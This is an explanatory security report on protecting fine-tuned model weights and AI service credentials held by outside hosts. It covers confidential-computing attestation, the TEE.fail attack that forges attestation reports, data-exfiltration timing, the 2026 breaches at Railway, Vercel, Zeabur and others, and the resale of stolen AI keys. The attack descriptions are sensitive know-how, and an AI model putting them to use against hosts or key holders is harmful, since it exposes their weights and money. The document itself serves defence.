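With confidential computing, the insurer releases the key only to a machine that has proved which software it is running and that its hardware protection is on.

1. **Measured start-up.** The host starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on part of a real one, with protection switched on. As the software loads, the system records a fingerprint of each piece, which would change if anyone altered a single byte. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's own software never has. Intel calls its version of the technology TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
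2. **Signed report.** The processor puts the fingerprints into a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The GPU signs a report of its own. NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs at the factory and never exposes it to software or to the host.
3. **Verification.** The insurer's checking program supplies a fresh random number that the report has to include, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The program then checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the ones the insurer expects.
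4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the insurer's key server sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this protected machine can open it.
5. **Decryption.** The protected machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host and neighbouring GPUs from reading the part of its memory where the weights sit.

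Through the fourth step, the host has only encrypted files. After the fifth, the weights are readable inside the protected machine and GPU, but the host's administrators can't access either by ordinary means.

GPU protections vary by model. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory and relies on blocking access to it. They say the newer Blackwell generation does encrypt its memory, as do Asad and Grunseid, but neither group tested this. A customer worried about someone physically probing a GPU should get memory encryption confirmed in writing. Large models are spread over several GPUs, so the links between them also matter. NVIDIA encrypts these links on Blackwell, but in a protected mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, it leaves them unencrypted to gain speed.

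Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is trustworthy. If the host's approved program writes every insurance claim to an ordinary log file outside the protected machine, the fingerprints will still match, but the host can read the log. Ideally, the insurer should build the software itself, or hire someone to inspect it and confirm that the inspected code produces the expected fingerprint.

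The large clouds make it hard for customers to verify what runs on protected machines. According to the Ritual essay, Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected machines but not the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the firmware to check it. Microsoft published the source of its equivalent layer, but customers can't confirm that the copy on Azure was built from it. The essay also describes an attack called BadAML. A host passes small configuration programs to a virtual machine at start-up, and a malicious program could read the machine's private memory. Intel's technology can include these programs in the fingerprint, but according to the essay, Google publishes no signed values to compare them with.

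Amazon's Nitro enclaves instead produce a single signed document that is easy to check. The essay doesn't count them as confidential computing in the Intel or AMD sense because they have no encrypted memory, and the customer has to trust Amazon for everything. More broadly, the essay concludes that customers of all three clouds still have to trust the operator. That seems right if the cloud company acts in bad faith. Trusting the operator is less of a problem if the attacker is an outsider with stolen administrator credentials, who would have to tamper with firmware or start-up data without the company noticing.

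### What the protection costs in speed

Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third. Most of the studies below measure throughput, the amount of text a machine generates in a given time.

| Study | Set-up | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7 billion weights | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7 and 30 billion weights | 15 and 17% |
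| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software, 8 billion weights | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software, 72 billion weights | Mostly about 1% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 229 billion weights | About 3% with long answers, 14% with short ones |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* on Google's cloud for Anonym, part of Mozilla. They give the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed, while the table divides by the normal speed. Their figures are the useful ones for planning because they show how many more machines a customer would need to do the same work. They recommend reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity. Users would also notice a delay, because the first word of an answer arrived 22% later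 on the smaller model and 28% later on the larger one. The larger model reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

It's unclear why Chrapek and colleagues found a much smaller slowdown on the same type of GPU with a model of similar size. They used a different cloud, an AMD processor and possibly better-suited software, and Wang and colleagues didn't identify what caused the slowdown they measured.

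Asad and Grunseid did trace it, on Blackwell B200 GPUs. They switched protection on and off on one server and kept everything else the same. The calculations themselves hardly slowed down. The cost came from the processor sending instructions to the GPU over an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds to each instruction. A common serving program called vLLM sends about 185 instructions each time it generates the next token for a group of requests:

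185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, so the instructions account for nearly all of it. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it as a single instruction removes most of that delay, and in a simplified test it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The losses of 34 to 39% had a related cause. Unpatched software stopped after every token to wait for an encrypted copy of the result.

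Both authors work at Confidential.ai, so they presumably have an interest in a low number, but they also published and explained the bad results. Their best cases agree with NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal speed. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200 as earlier work found on the H100. The loss is high for short inputs and few simultaneous requests, and it shrinks as input length and the number of requests grow.

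The insurer turns long claims into short summaries, which is the worst case on eight GPUs. The GPUs have to exchange encrypted data while processing each claim, and a 250-token answer is too short to make up for that delay. But the insurer's 140 GB model fits on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, and a single GPU has no links to other GPUs to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured almost no loss of throughput for answers of about 250 tokens on one GPU with patched software. Even a 15% loss would only lengthen the insurer's daily work from 21 minutes to 25. A company that keeps fifty GPUs busy all day would have to buy eight or nine more to make up for the same loss.

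Loading is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers into a protected GPU at 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without protection, so a 140 GB model would take 40 seconds to load instead of about three. This matters only if a host keeps swapping models. They didn't time start-up or attestation, and none of these studies estimates the staff time needed to maintain the list of expected fingerprints. Staff must change that list after every software update, or the key server won't release the key and the service will stop. For a small customer, this work is probably a bigger burden than the lost speed.

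A small model can also run on a protected CPU without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that for a model with 7 billion weights and few simultaneous requests, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on these protected areas, which are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

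The encryption on these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. By watching for repeats, the researchers recovered the secret key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to authenticate its reports. With that key they could sign a report for any software, including software running without protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own and ran GPU work unprotected while the checks still passed.

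So the attack undermines the second step, the signed report, on which every later step depends. Suppose an intruder has stolen a host's credentials, as at Fireworks, and has separately extracted a signing key from a server they own. If the insurer's key server accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the intruder could present a forged report and receive the key to the weights without visiting the host's data centre. Calling the attack "physical" therefore understates it, because the attacker needs physical access to only one suitable machine, which can be their own.

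Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope after the research. Intel says its 2021 documentation already set out that limit, and that it doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no mitigations, and that there was no evidence at the time of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory.

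The manufacturers did state the limit in advance. But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is the threat this technology is supposed to counter. The objection is strong for a customer that buys confidential computing to avoid trusting the host, because the host's staff can open the server. It is weaker for a customer that trusts a large cloud company's guards and fears remote intruders. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google and is quoted in the Ritual essay, considers eliminating the need to trust the host a bad goal. She thinks the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

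Intel told the researchers that a software update can't fix the encryption on existing processors. Its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have a stronger memory mode that helps against Battering RAM, a different attack that interferes with memory addresses. TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, so the mode probably doesn't stop it. Intel (2026) lists this "cryptographic integrity" mode and a "logical integrity" mode, and a customer can ask the host which one is switched on.

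The more useful defences check where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify a machine's location, and allow-lists, where the customer accepts reports only from processors it knows to be in a secure building. With an allow-list, the customer would reject reports signed with a key taken from the intruder's own server, because that server isn't on the list. Intel has published a design in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a given processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and cancels the old statement. The tools for this design hadn't shipped when the Ritual essay appeared. By then, Microsoft's Azure provided a statement that a machine was in its cloud, but Google's ordinary protected machines did not.

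Confidential computing without an allow-list or a location check is now hard to recommend to the insurer as a defence against a determined thief. With either one, it still limits the threat to the few people who can physically reach the host's servers, rather than anyone who has stolen an administrator's password.

### How long a thief needs to copy a model

An intruder who reaches readable weights still has to copy them out. At eight bits per byte, 140 GB is 1,120 billion bits, so the copy takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes, at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. A customer or host can cap outgoing traffic well below that speed.

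| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days | 130 days |
| The same weights, compressed to half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3 days | 32 days |
| An adapter | 200 MB | 2 seconds | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |

Stealing a full model at one megabit per second takes almost two weeks, which gives the defender time to notice. A thief who accepts slightly worse answers can compress the model first and finish in about three days. If the defender stops the transfer partway, the thief has only an incomplete model, as the attackers at Fireworks may have had.

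At the same speed, an attacker can copy out an adapter in less than half an hour, so the cap does little to protect a customer whose only secret is an adapter to a public model.

A limit on the total amount of data sent out works better than a limit on speed if the machine has a narrow job. The insurer's summaries come to about 5 megabytes a day, at four bytes per token. If the allowance were 20 megabytes a day, a thief could use the spare 15 and would need 13 days to copy a 200-megabyte adapter and more than 25 years to copy the full model. However, the service stops when the insurer has an unusually busy day, so someone has to be able to raise the limit quickly.

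Limits on outbound data only work on machines that serve one customer or one purpose. Fireworks has reported more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At four bytes each, that is 160 terabytes, so a stolen 140 GB model would add less than a thousandth and nobody would notice it in the total. A host of that size has to set limits on each machine. The limits also have to cover storage, because if a stolen key opens a bucket holding the same weights, the thief can download them from there at full speed.

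### RAND's security levels

How much of this protection a customer needs depends on who might want the weights. Many people in AI assess this with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary of the same title from Irregular, the company of one of the report's co-authors, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights. The report estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and defines five security levels to match.

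*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a system at level 1 can fend off amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand organised cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 is meant to protect an organisation that a state has made a priority target. The speaker mentions that some AI developers still kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Weights kept on a laptop can be stolen from it even if the company's data centre is well secured.

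A forgotten checkpoint on an outside host's development machine can lower the level in the same way. The financially motivated group that Fireworks described would probably fall around the middle of the scale or below, and Storm-0940 towards the top.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the approach from weights to the know-how behind them. It lists 44 ways to steal that know-how and sets out five further levels. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it exists in code, documents and conversations, and someone may give it away by letting a visitor see a screen. A fine-tuning provider can learn a good deal of it from a customer's training script, evaluators and choice of data. Traffic limits can't protect a 50-kilobyte script, which takes less than half a second to copy even at one megabit per second.

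RAND describes the newer framework as descriptive rather than prescriptive, so it sets no requirements for hosts, and no auditor seems to certify hosts at particular levels. A customer can still ask a host which attackers its defences are designed to stop, and whether the answer applies to every machine that will hold a copy of the weights. For the insurer's house-style adapter, a provider that can keep out ordinary criminals and deletes its copies promptly is probably enough. A company whose main asset is a model it spent millions training has much more reason to pay for confidential computing with an allow-list, or for its own guarded machines.

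## Issuing and storing the credentials that connect customer and provider

The customer and the provider have to exchange credentials wherever the weights run, and many attackers in 2026 targeted those credentials first. The insurer gives the fine-tuning provider a key to the bucket that holds its old claims. It also stores on the provider's platform its keys to other services, such as the key its evaluator uses to get a second score from another AI company's model.

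A thief who gets the bucket key can copy the insurer's files, as the attackers at Fireworks did with Cursor's bucket. The insurer issued that key, so it can limit what the key opens, log its use and cancel it. A stolen key to the other AI company lets the thief run models there at the insurer's expense, and the insurer depends on whatever limits that company offers. The insurer's own logs don't record the theft or the misuse, because both happen on other companies' systems.

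### Why attackers look for environment variables

A program can't use an encrypted key, so a hosting platform has to decrypt the keys in a customer's environment variables each time it starts that customer's program. The platform therefore usually has a credential that can decrypt every customer's variables. In October 2026 an intruder at Railway, which hosts applications for developers, got such a credential along with encrypted variables from the company's database. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports Railway's estimate that up to 100,000 customer workspaces were affected, which is not a count of confirmed thefts.

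Variable names also help a thief find keys, because programmers tend to call an OpenAI key something like OPENAI_API_KEY. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the intruder at Railway ran database queries for names that matched AI companies' keys and favoured customers who stored many variables.

Some variables leak without a break-in. Researchers at Stanford and UC Davis scanned about 10 million web pages and found 1,748 working keys (Totten, 2026, *Stanford Found 1,748 API Keys on the Open Web*). Most were in the JavaScript code that websites send to visitors' browsers, often because a build tool had copied a variable into that code while packaging the site. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months.

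### Vercel and Braintrust

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, lost customers' variables in April 2026 through an AI tool that the company had never signed up for. At least one employee had registered for Context.ai's office software with a Vercel work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Such grants use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act in someone's account without the password. Google issues the application a token, and whoever holds the token has the access the employee approved.

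An intruder at Context.ai stole OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, the intruder took over an employee's account and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro points out that OAuth access doesn't depend on the password, so a strong password and MFA on the employee's account would have done little to stop the intruder once the token was stolen.

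Vercel encrypted all its customers' variables in storage. Customers could also mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value back. Anyone with the right access inside Vercel, including the intruder, could read unmarked variables, which could include database passwords. Vercel (2026) first identified a limited group of affected customers, then widened its review to the logs that record each time a variable is read.

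The intruder had about two months before Vercel disclosed the breach, based on the February 2026 start date given by Trend Micro (2026). Trend Micro had first given June 2024, which would have meant 22 months, but changed the date after Context.ai published its own account. IT Brew's early account, *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026), needs correction because it dates the Context.ai breach to 2024 and names the criminal group ShinyHunters as the attacker. Somebody claimed the attack under that name, but the group denied involvement, according to Help Net Security.

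A company can prevent much of this by requiring an administrator to approve any outside application before it gets access to a work account. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant the permissions without such approval. Approval is an imperfect safeguard because administrators get many requests, and an application approved for calendars may later request access to email.

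A month later, hackers got into an Amazon cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor their AI systems. They probably reached customers' keys to AI companies' models, which Braintrust stored to run tests. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May and wrote to customers the next day. At that point it had confirmed one affected customer, and three more had reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

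These were organisation-level keys, so a thief could probably use them on behalf of a whole company. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, a security firm, told SecurityWeek that every AI testing and monitoring tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse". That description seems to fit what happened in October, though his firm works in this field.

### The October wave

On 30 October 2026, *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, by Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz, listed nine platforms that had disclosed incidents that month. The affected companies reported the causes given below while their investigations were mostly unfinished.

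| Platform | Date | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Misuse of internal credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 October | An "industry-wide attack", with no specific cause |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Long-lived administrator credentials stored unencrypted |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | An old system that it was retiring |
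| Railway | 20 October | An unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' programs |
| Warp | 23 October | A dependency on an outside vendor |
| CommandCode | 28 October | An attempt at distillation, with no account of how the attackers got in |
| Northflank | 30 October | Still under investigation |

Wiz added Trigger.dev and Nvidia's Brev to the list on 2 November and Chainstack the next day. It then added kernel.sh and Blacksmith, bringing the total to 14. The list had reached 15 by the time iTnews reported on Railway. Wiz also saw posts about an attack on RunPod but couldn't confirm them.

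Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure, said it had put a monitoring tool called Grafana on the open internet for testing and left the default administrator password in place. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the attacker got in on 26 October, found machine credentials that also worked on the live systems, and reached those systems on 29 October. Wiz's list dates the incident from the 29th, leaving out the first three days.

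The date given for Zeabur varies more between sources because it had two breaches. *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) describes an intrusion on 27 August. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) covers that intrusion and a second on 14 and 15 October, in which the attacker read the names and values of more than 3.2 million variables. Wiz's October list includes only the second breach, after which Zeabur decided to close.

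The evidence doesn't show that one attacker was behind all these incidents. Attackers got into one company through an exposed test tool and another through an unknown software flaw, and Wiz found no shared way in. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents, but different criminals who use the same public tools and sell to the same buyers would leave much the same traces.

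October was also a bad month for breaches outside AI. Many of the 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed put the rise in breaches between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. These firms have a commercial interest in reporting a rise, but several gave their own case counts. A general rise of that size makes it more plausible that the attacks on AI platforms were separate.

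### What a stolen model key is worth

Wiz traced two stolen keys to the same breached platform, including the one thieves used for about 800,000 calls. The platform's machines had previously used both keys heavily. Someone first tested each key from a home internet address within 30 minutes of the theft. The tester's request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but the next request, for Opus 5.5, worked. A small program then made the low-volume daily checks, using the two keys about a minute apart.

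Mass use of the first key began on the fourth day. The thieves tried models from several companies to see which ones the key gave access to, then measured how much traffic the account could take. Bulk traffic started 22 seconds later. Read and McCarthy report that about 90% of the calls over the next 30 hours, all to Amazon's Bedrock, succeeded. The key worked in any region of Amazon's cloud, so the thieves could spread out their requests, and Amazon slowed or refused only about 6% for exceeding its limits.

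The second key had restrictions, but they didn't prevent its misuse. Seven days after the theft, it turned up in what looked like a resale pool. From there, Infobae reports, a single address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of which succeeded. Wiz hasn't publicly described the restrictions in enough detail to explain why they failed. Wiz values the combined usage of both keys at more than $100,000 at list prices.

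Criminals were already trading in such keys before October. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in the winter of 2025–26 in which Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions. The groups divided the work of finding, testing and selling access. In November 2026, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* added evidence from break-ins that the company's Mandiant staff had investigated at financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

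Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that some bills reached $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Google's researchers also found services that pool stolen access and resell it. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250. A supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls on one victim's account in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. A reseller that paid for those calls itself would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover them. Google concludes that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys, which seems right.

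Two victims, OpenCode and CommandCode, instead blamed distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. A third, Railway, thinks thieves sold its customers' keys for that purpose. None of the three has published proof, and UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* notes that experts whom TechCrunch consulted questioned OpenCode's claim. The customer is charged the same for either use.

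Who pays for the misuse of a customer's key depends on the AI company. Railway estimates the misuse of its customers' keys at $740,000. According to Railway's account in iTnews, Amazon and Google had begun refunds, OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one, Anthropic was still in discussions, and OpenRouter was enforcing its no-refund terms. Railway promised to cover whatever the AI companies didn't refund. A smaller platform might not be able to do that, so the insurer should find out each AI company's refund policy before storing a key anywhere.

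### Giving the provider access to storage

The insurer starts by creating a separate identity for each provider, used for nothing else. If two providers share a key, the insurer can't tell from its logs which one a thief broke into, and cancelling the key interrupts both. Keys stored on a platform should be separated too. If Braintrust's customers had created a key for testing only, they could have cancelled it without interrupting their live products. Separation achieves little if every identity has the same broad permissions, or if one identity can read a file containing the key to another.

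The insurer should avoid giving the provider a permanent key if it can. Ted Shorter of the security firm Keyfactor told IT Brew that long-lived API keys are "effectively just 'fixed passwords'". The usual alternative is workload identity federation, in which the provider's program proves its identity and gets a temporary credential.

Suppose a fine-tuning job needs the claims file. When the job starts, the provider's platform gives it a signed statement that identifies the job and its customer. The job sends this statement to the insurer's cloud, which checks that the provider signed it, that it names the insurer's account, and that the provider issued it for this cloud rather than another service. If all three checks pass, the cloud issues a credential that can read one folder and expires after an hour, so nobody has to store a secret between jobs.

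A one-hour expiry would have ended the thieves' access long before the mass use on the fourth and seventh days, unless they could get new tokens. It wouldn't have prevented the test calls that Wiz saw within 30 minutes.

At Railway, the intruder got valid cloud credentials through a misconfigured identity binding in the company's own systems. An identity binding is the rule that decides which program gets which temporary credential. A customer can make a similar mistake by accepting any statement that the provider signs, including statements for other customers' jobs. The insurer should test for this mistake by running a job from a second account and confirming that its cloud refuses the request.

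Federation also fails if the attacker can change the program that asks for the token. In November 2026, attackers with stolen developer accounts inserted code into GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, to collect secrets and cloud keys. InfoCity's *Кибератаки и сбои ноября затронули мировых IT-гигантов* (2026) cites Endor Labs' count of more than 8,900 affected code repositories and at least 1,806 with stolen credentials. A build job containing the attackers' code can request a temporary credential as easily as the original job could, and the code may copy the files before the credential expires.

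### Narrowing what each key can do

The insurer can grant read access to one folder in the claims bucket, without permission to write or to list other folders. It can also restrict its key for the second AI company to the model that the evaluator uses. The thieves in Wiz's first case wanted expensive models, and three quarters of their successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus series. A key that works only with a small, cheap model would probably sell for less.

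Zeabur's August breach shows what can happen without such limits. According to Lin, the attacker found old Zeabur keys with no restrictions or expiry dates. One belonged to an administrator and gave access to an internal program's variables, which included the root key to Zeabur's Amazon account, the most powerful credential such an account has. The attacker began using the root key within 3 minutes and 21 seconds of reading it. Later the attacker took over a clean-up job whose database credential gave read access to far more data than the job needed, including customers' variables.

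A key's narrow permissions can widen without the customer changing the key. Google once described some of its keys, such as those for maps on websites, as safe to publish. When a developer switched on Google's Gemini models in a project, the project's existing keys gained access to them. *3,000 Google API Keys Just Got a Lot More Dangerous* (Totten, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 working keys of this type on the open internet. One developer who usually spent $180 a month reported charges of $82,314 over two days. The insurer should therefore restrict each key to a list of named services, even if the key currently does little.

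Outside providers also shouldn't have permission to enable new services in a customer's cloud account. In several LLMjacking incidents that Mandiant investigated, the victim wasn't using its cloud's AI services, and the attackers turned them on with stolen keys.

What a credential can open also depends on the systems that check it. Railway intended its build credential for tasks such as uploading finished programs, but an internal workflow system accepted it too, which exposed the company's source code. The insurer can test its own systems for this flaw by trying a provider's key on resources the key shouldn't open.

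### Capping calls and spending

In Wiz's first case, 90% of 800,000 calls is 720,000 successful ones. Over 30 hours that comes to

720,000 / 30 = 24,000 calls an hour

A cap of 500 an hour would have allowed 15,000 in all, about 2% as many. The insurer needs 5,000 summaries a day, or 208 an hour if spread evenly, so it could work within that cap as long as it didn't send the whole day's claims at once.

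The saving in money is harder to estimate. Wiz's two keys were used for roughly 1.7 million successful calls, which cost something over $100,000, or about 6 cents each. At that price, the cap would have cut the bill in the first case from about $42,000 to $900. But the calls billed to Jet Night's victim cost nearly $2 each, presumably because the prompts were much longer or the models more expensive. At $2 a call, 15,000 calls would cost $30,000. The insurer should therefore limit spending as well as calls. If its summaries cost a cent each, it spends $50 a day, and a daily limit of $100 would cap a thief's spending at that amount.

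This has to be a hard limit that makes the service refuse further requests. Many budget settings only send an email, and billing figures often arrive hours late. Jet Night's supplier was spending about $125,000 an hour of the victim's money, so an alert read the next morning would come too late.

Caps do less against a patient thief. At 500 calls an hour, a thief could make 360,000 in a 30-day month, half as many as in Wiz's first case. A thief can also use up the insurer's allowance and stop its summaries, so someone has to be available to cancel the key and issue a new one. The cap also has to apply to the whole account, because an intruder with administrative rights can create more keys. The attacker at Zeabur created keys this way in August, though Zeabur found no use of them.

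### Storing keys and replacing them

A secrets manager is a service that stores keys in encrypted form, gives them to approved programs on request and records each request. It keeps keys out of source code and chat messages, and lets the insurer replace a key in one place. If a provider's platform has a setting that stops people from reading a key after it is saved, as Vercel's does, the insurer should use it for every key.

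Neither protects a key from an intruder who controls the program that receives it. If the secrets manager belongs to the provider, an intruder with enough access there may also be able to decrypt its contents, as at Railway. After its August breach, Zeabur sensibly began storing variables on customers' own dedicated servers instead of in its central database. But that would not have protected variables on the 101 dedicated servers, belonging to 92 customers, that the attacker logged in to with full control in October, according to Cybernews.

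The insurer can go further and keep the other AI company's key on its own side. The evaluator would send its request to a gateway, a small service that the insurer runs, and the gateway would add the key and pass the request on. An intruder at the fine-tuning provider would then find only a gateway credential, which the insurer can limit to scoring summaries. But the gateway becomes a target. In one break-in that Google's researchers describe, the attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM, a common gateway program, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

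OpenCode's Console worked much like a gateway run by OpenCode. It stored each team's keys and made requests for the members, who never saw the keys. This protected the keys from careless members, but they were exposed when someone broke into OpenCode's old system. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that 1.4% of Console users were affected. OpenCode was already retiring the system, just as Zeabur was retiring its old keys. A customer that moves to a provider's newer product should ask what happened to the keys it stored in the old one.

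Scheduled rotation means replacing a key at fixed intervals whether or not anyone has stolen it. In Wiz's first case, the delay before mass use was four days. If a key lasts R days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the chance that rotation comes within the next four days is 4/R. Rotating every 90 days would have prevented the mass use about 4% of the time, every 30 days 13%, and every week 57%. Quarterly rotation, a common policy, does little against thieves this quick, but it still helps with forgotten keys, like those the Stanford researchers found after a year in public.

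Rotation also fails when someone misses a key. Some of Zeabur's administrator tokens had been active since January 2024 with no expiry date, and they still worked after the company replaced its internal credentials following the August breach. Zeabur thinks the October attacker may have obtained its means of access in August, but this is unconfirmed. InfoCity reports that the security company Barracuda described another break-in, in which an intruder used a former contractor's uncancelled key to reach about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours. Setting an expiry date on every key is safer than relying on a calendar reminder, because a forgotten key will then stop working.

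The insurer also has to cancel the old key at the company that issued it. Fireworks warns that deleting a stored key from its platform doesn't invalidate the original. The security firm Safeguard advises trying the old key afterwards to make sure the service rejects it, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Valid credentials from the provider's own network

Network restrictions are among the most effective measures against resale. The insurer configures its cloud, or the other AI company's service if it offers the setting, to accept a key only from the provider's known addresses. In both of Wiz's cases, the first test of the key came from a home internet connection, so restricting the keys to the breached platform's addresses would have blocked those tests.

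The address restriction fails if the attacker works from inside the provider, because the request then comes from an approved address with a valid credential. This probably happened with Uber's licences. On a shared platform the attacker may not need that access, because many customers' programs often reach the internet through the same few addresses. Someone with a stolen key could open an account there and send requests from an address the insurer trusts. Some providers sell dedicated addresses, which prevent this but don't stop an attacker inside the provider's own systems.

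The insurer can still limit when an attacker inside the provider has access to the storage folder. It can create the storage permission when it starts a fine-tuning job and set it to expire when the job should be done. If the insurer runs one three-hour job a week, the folder is open for 3 of the week's 168 hours. An intruder who spends a single afternoon at the provider will probably find it closed, but one who stays for a week can copy everything in it while the job runs, so the insurer should put only that job's file in the folder.

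## Limiting what vendors' staff and contractors can reach

A fine-tuning job needs one file for a few hours, so the insurer can issue a credential that expires when the job ends. Vendors' staff are harder to limit because their work is less predictable and they often need to read the data. A support engineer at the hosting provider may open the insurer's request logs to find out why summaries are failing. Data-labelling contractors read claims and write or grade example summaries for training. Outside evaluators test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. An outsourced help desk can reset everyone else's passwords.

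### Why the accounts stay open

When an employee leaves the insurer, the personnel department tells IT to close the account, but the insurer may never hear that a vendor's labelling contractor has left. The vendor's project manager knows the work is over, yet only the insurer's administrator can close the contractor's account. The administrator has little reason to hurry, because closing an account too early brings complaints and leaving it open causes no trouble until someone misuses it.

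High turnover makes contractors' access harder to limit. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, citing New York Magazine, describes conditions at Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data. Contracts there often end abruptly, and the company doesn't tell workers whose AI they are training. If the client doesn't know the workers' names either, it can't tell which accounts to close when they leave.

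Suppose 40 people at various vendors have accounts at the insurer, and each needs three two-hour sessions a month. Together they work 240 hours, but over a 30-day month their accounts are open for

40 × 720 = 28,800 hours

If the accounts worked only during agreed sessions, a stolen password would be useless more than 99% of the time.

### Mercor and the poisoned LiteLLM package

In March 2026 attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program. Mercor was among the companies affected. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor is valued at $10 billion, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

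There doesn't seem to be a confirmed list of what the attackers took. The Record reported that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, while Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives an alleged total of about 4 terabytes. Reports tied the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, and it's unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. TechCrunch reviewed a sample that referred to Slack data and included videos that appeared to show workers talking with Mercor's AI systems.

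By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

The AI laboratories had a different worry, because a competitor can learn how a laboratory trains its models from the instructions labellers receive and the examples they grade. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Futurism considers it very likely that the theft exposed sensitive information from Mercor's clients, but Fortune describes the exposure of clients' datasets and projects as unconfirmed, which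 fits the evidence better. Meta's pause was sensible because it kept new material from Mercor while the company was still investigating, but it couldn't protect anything Mercor already had.

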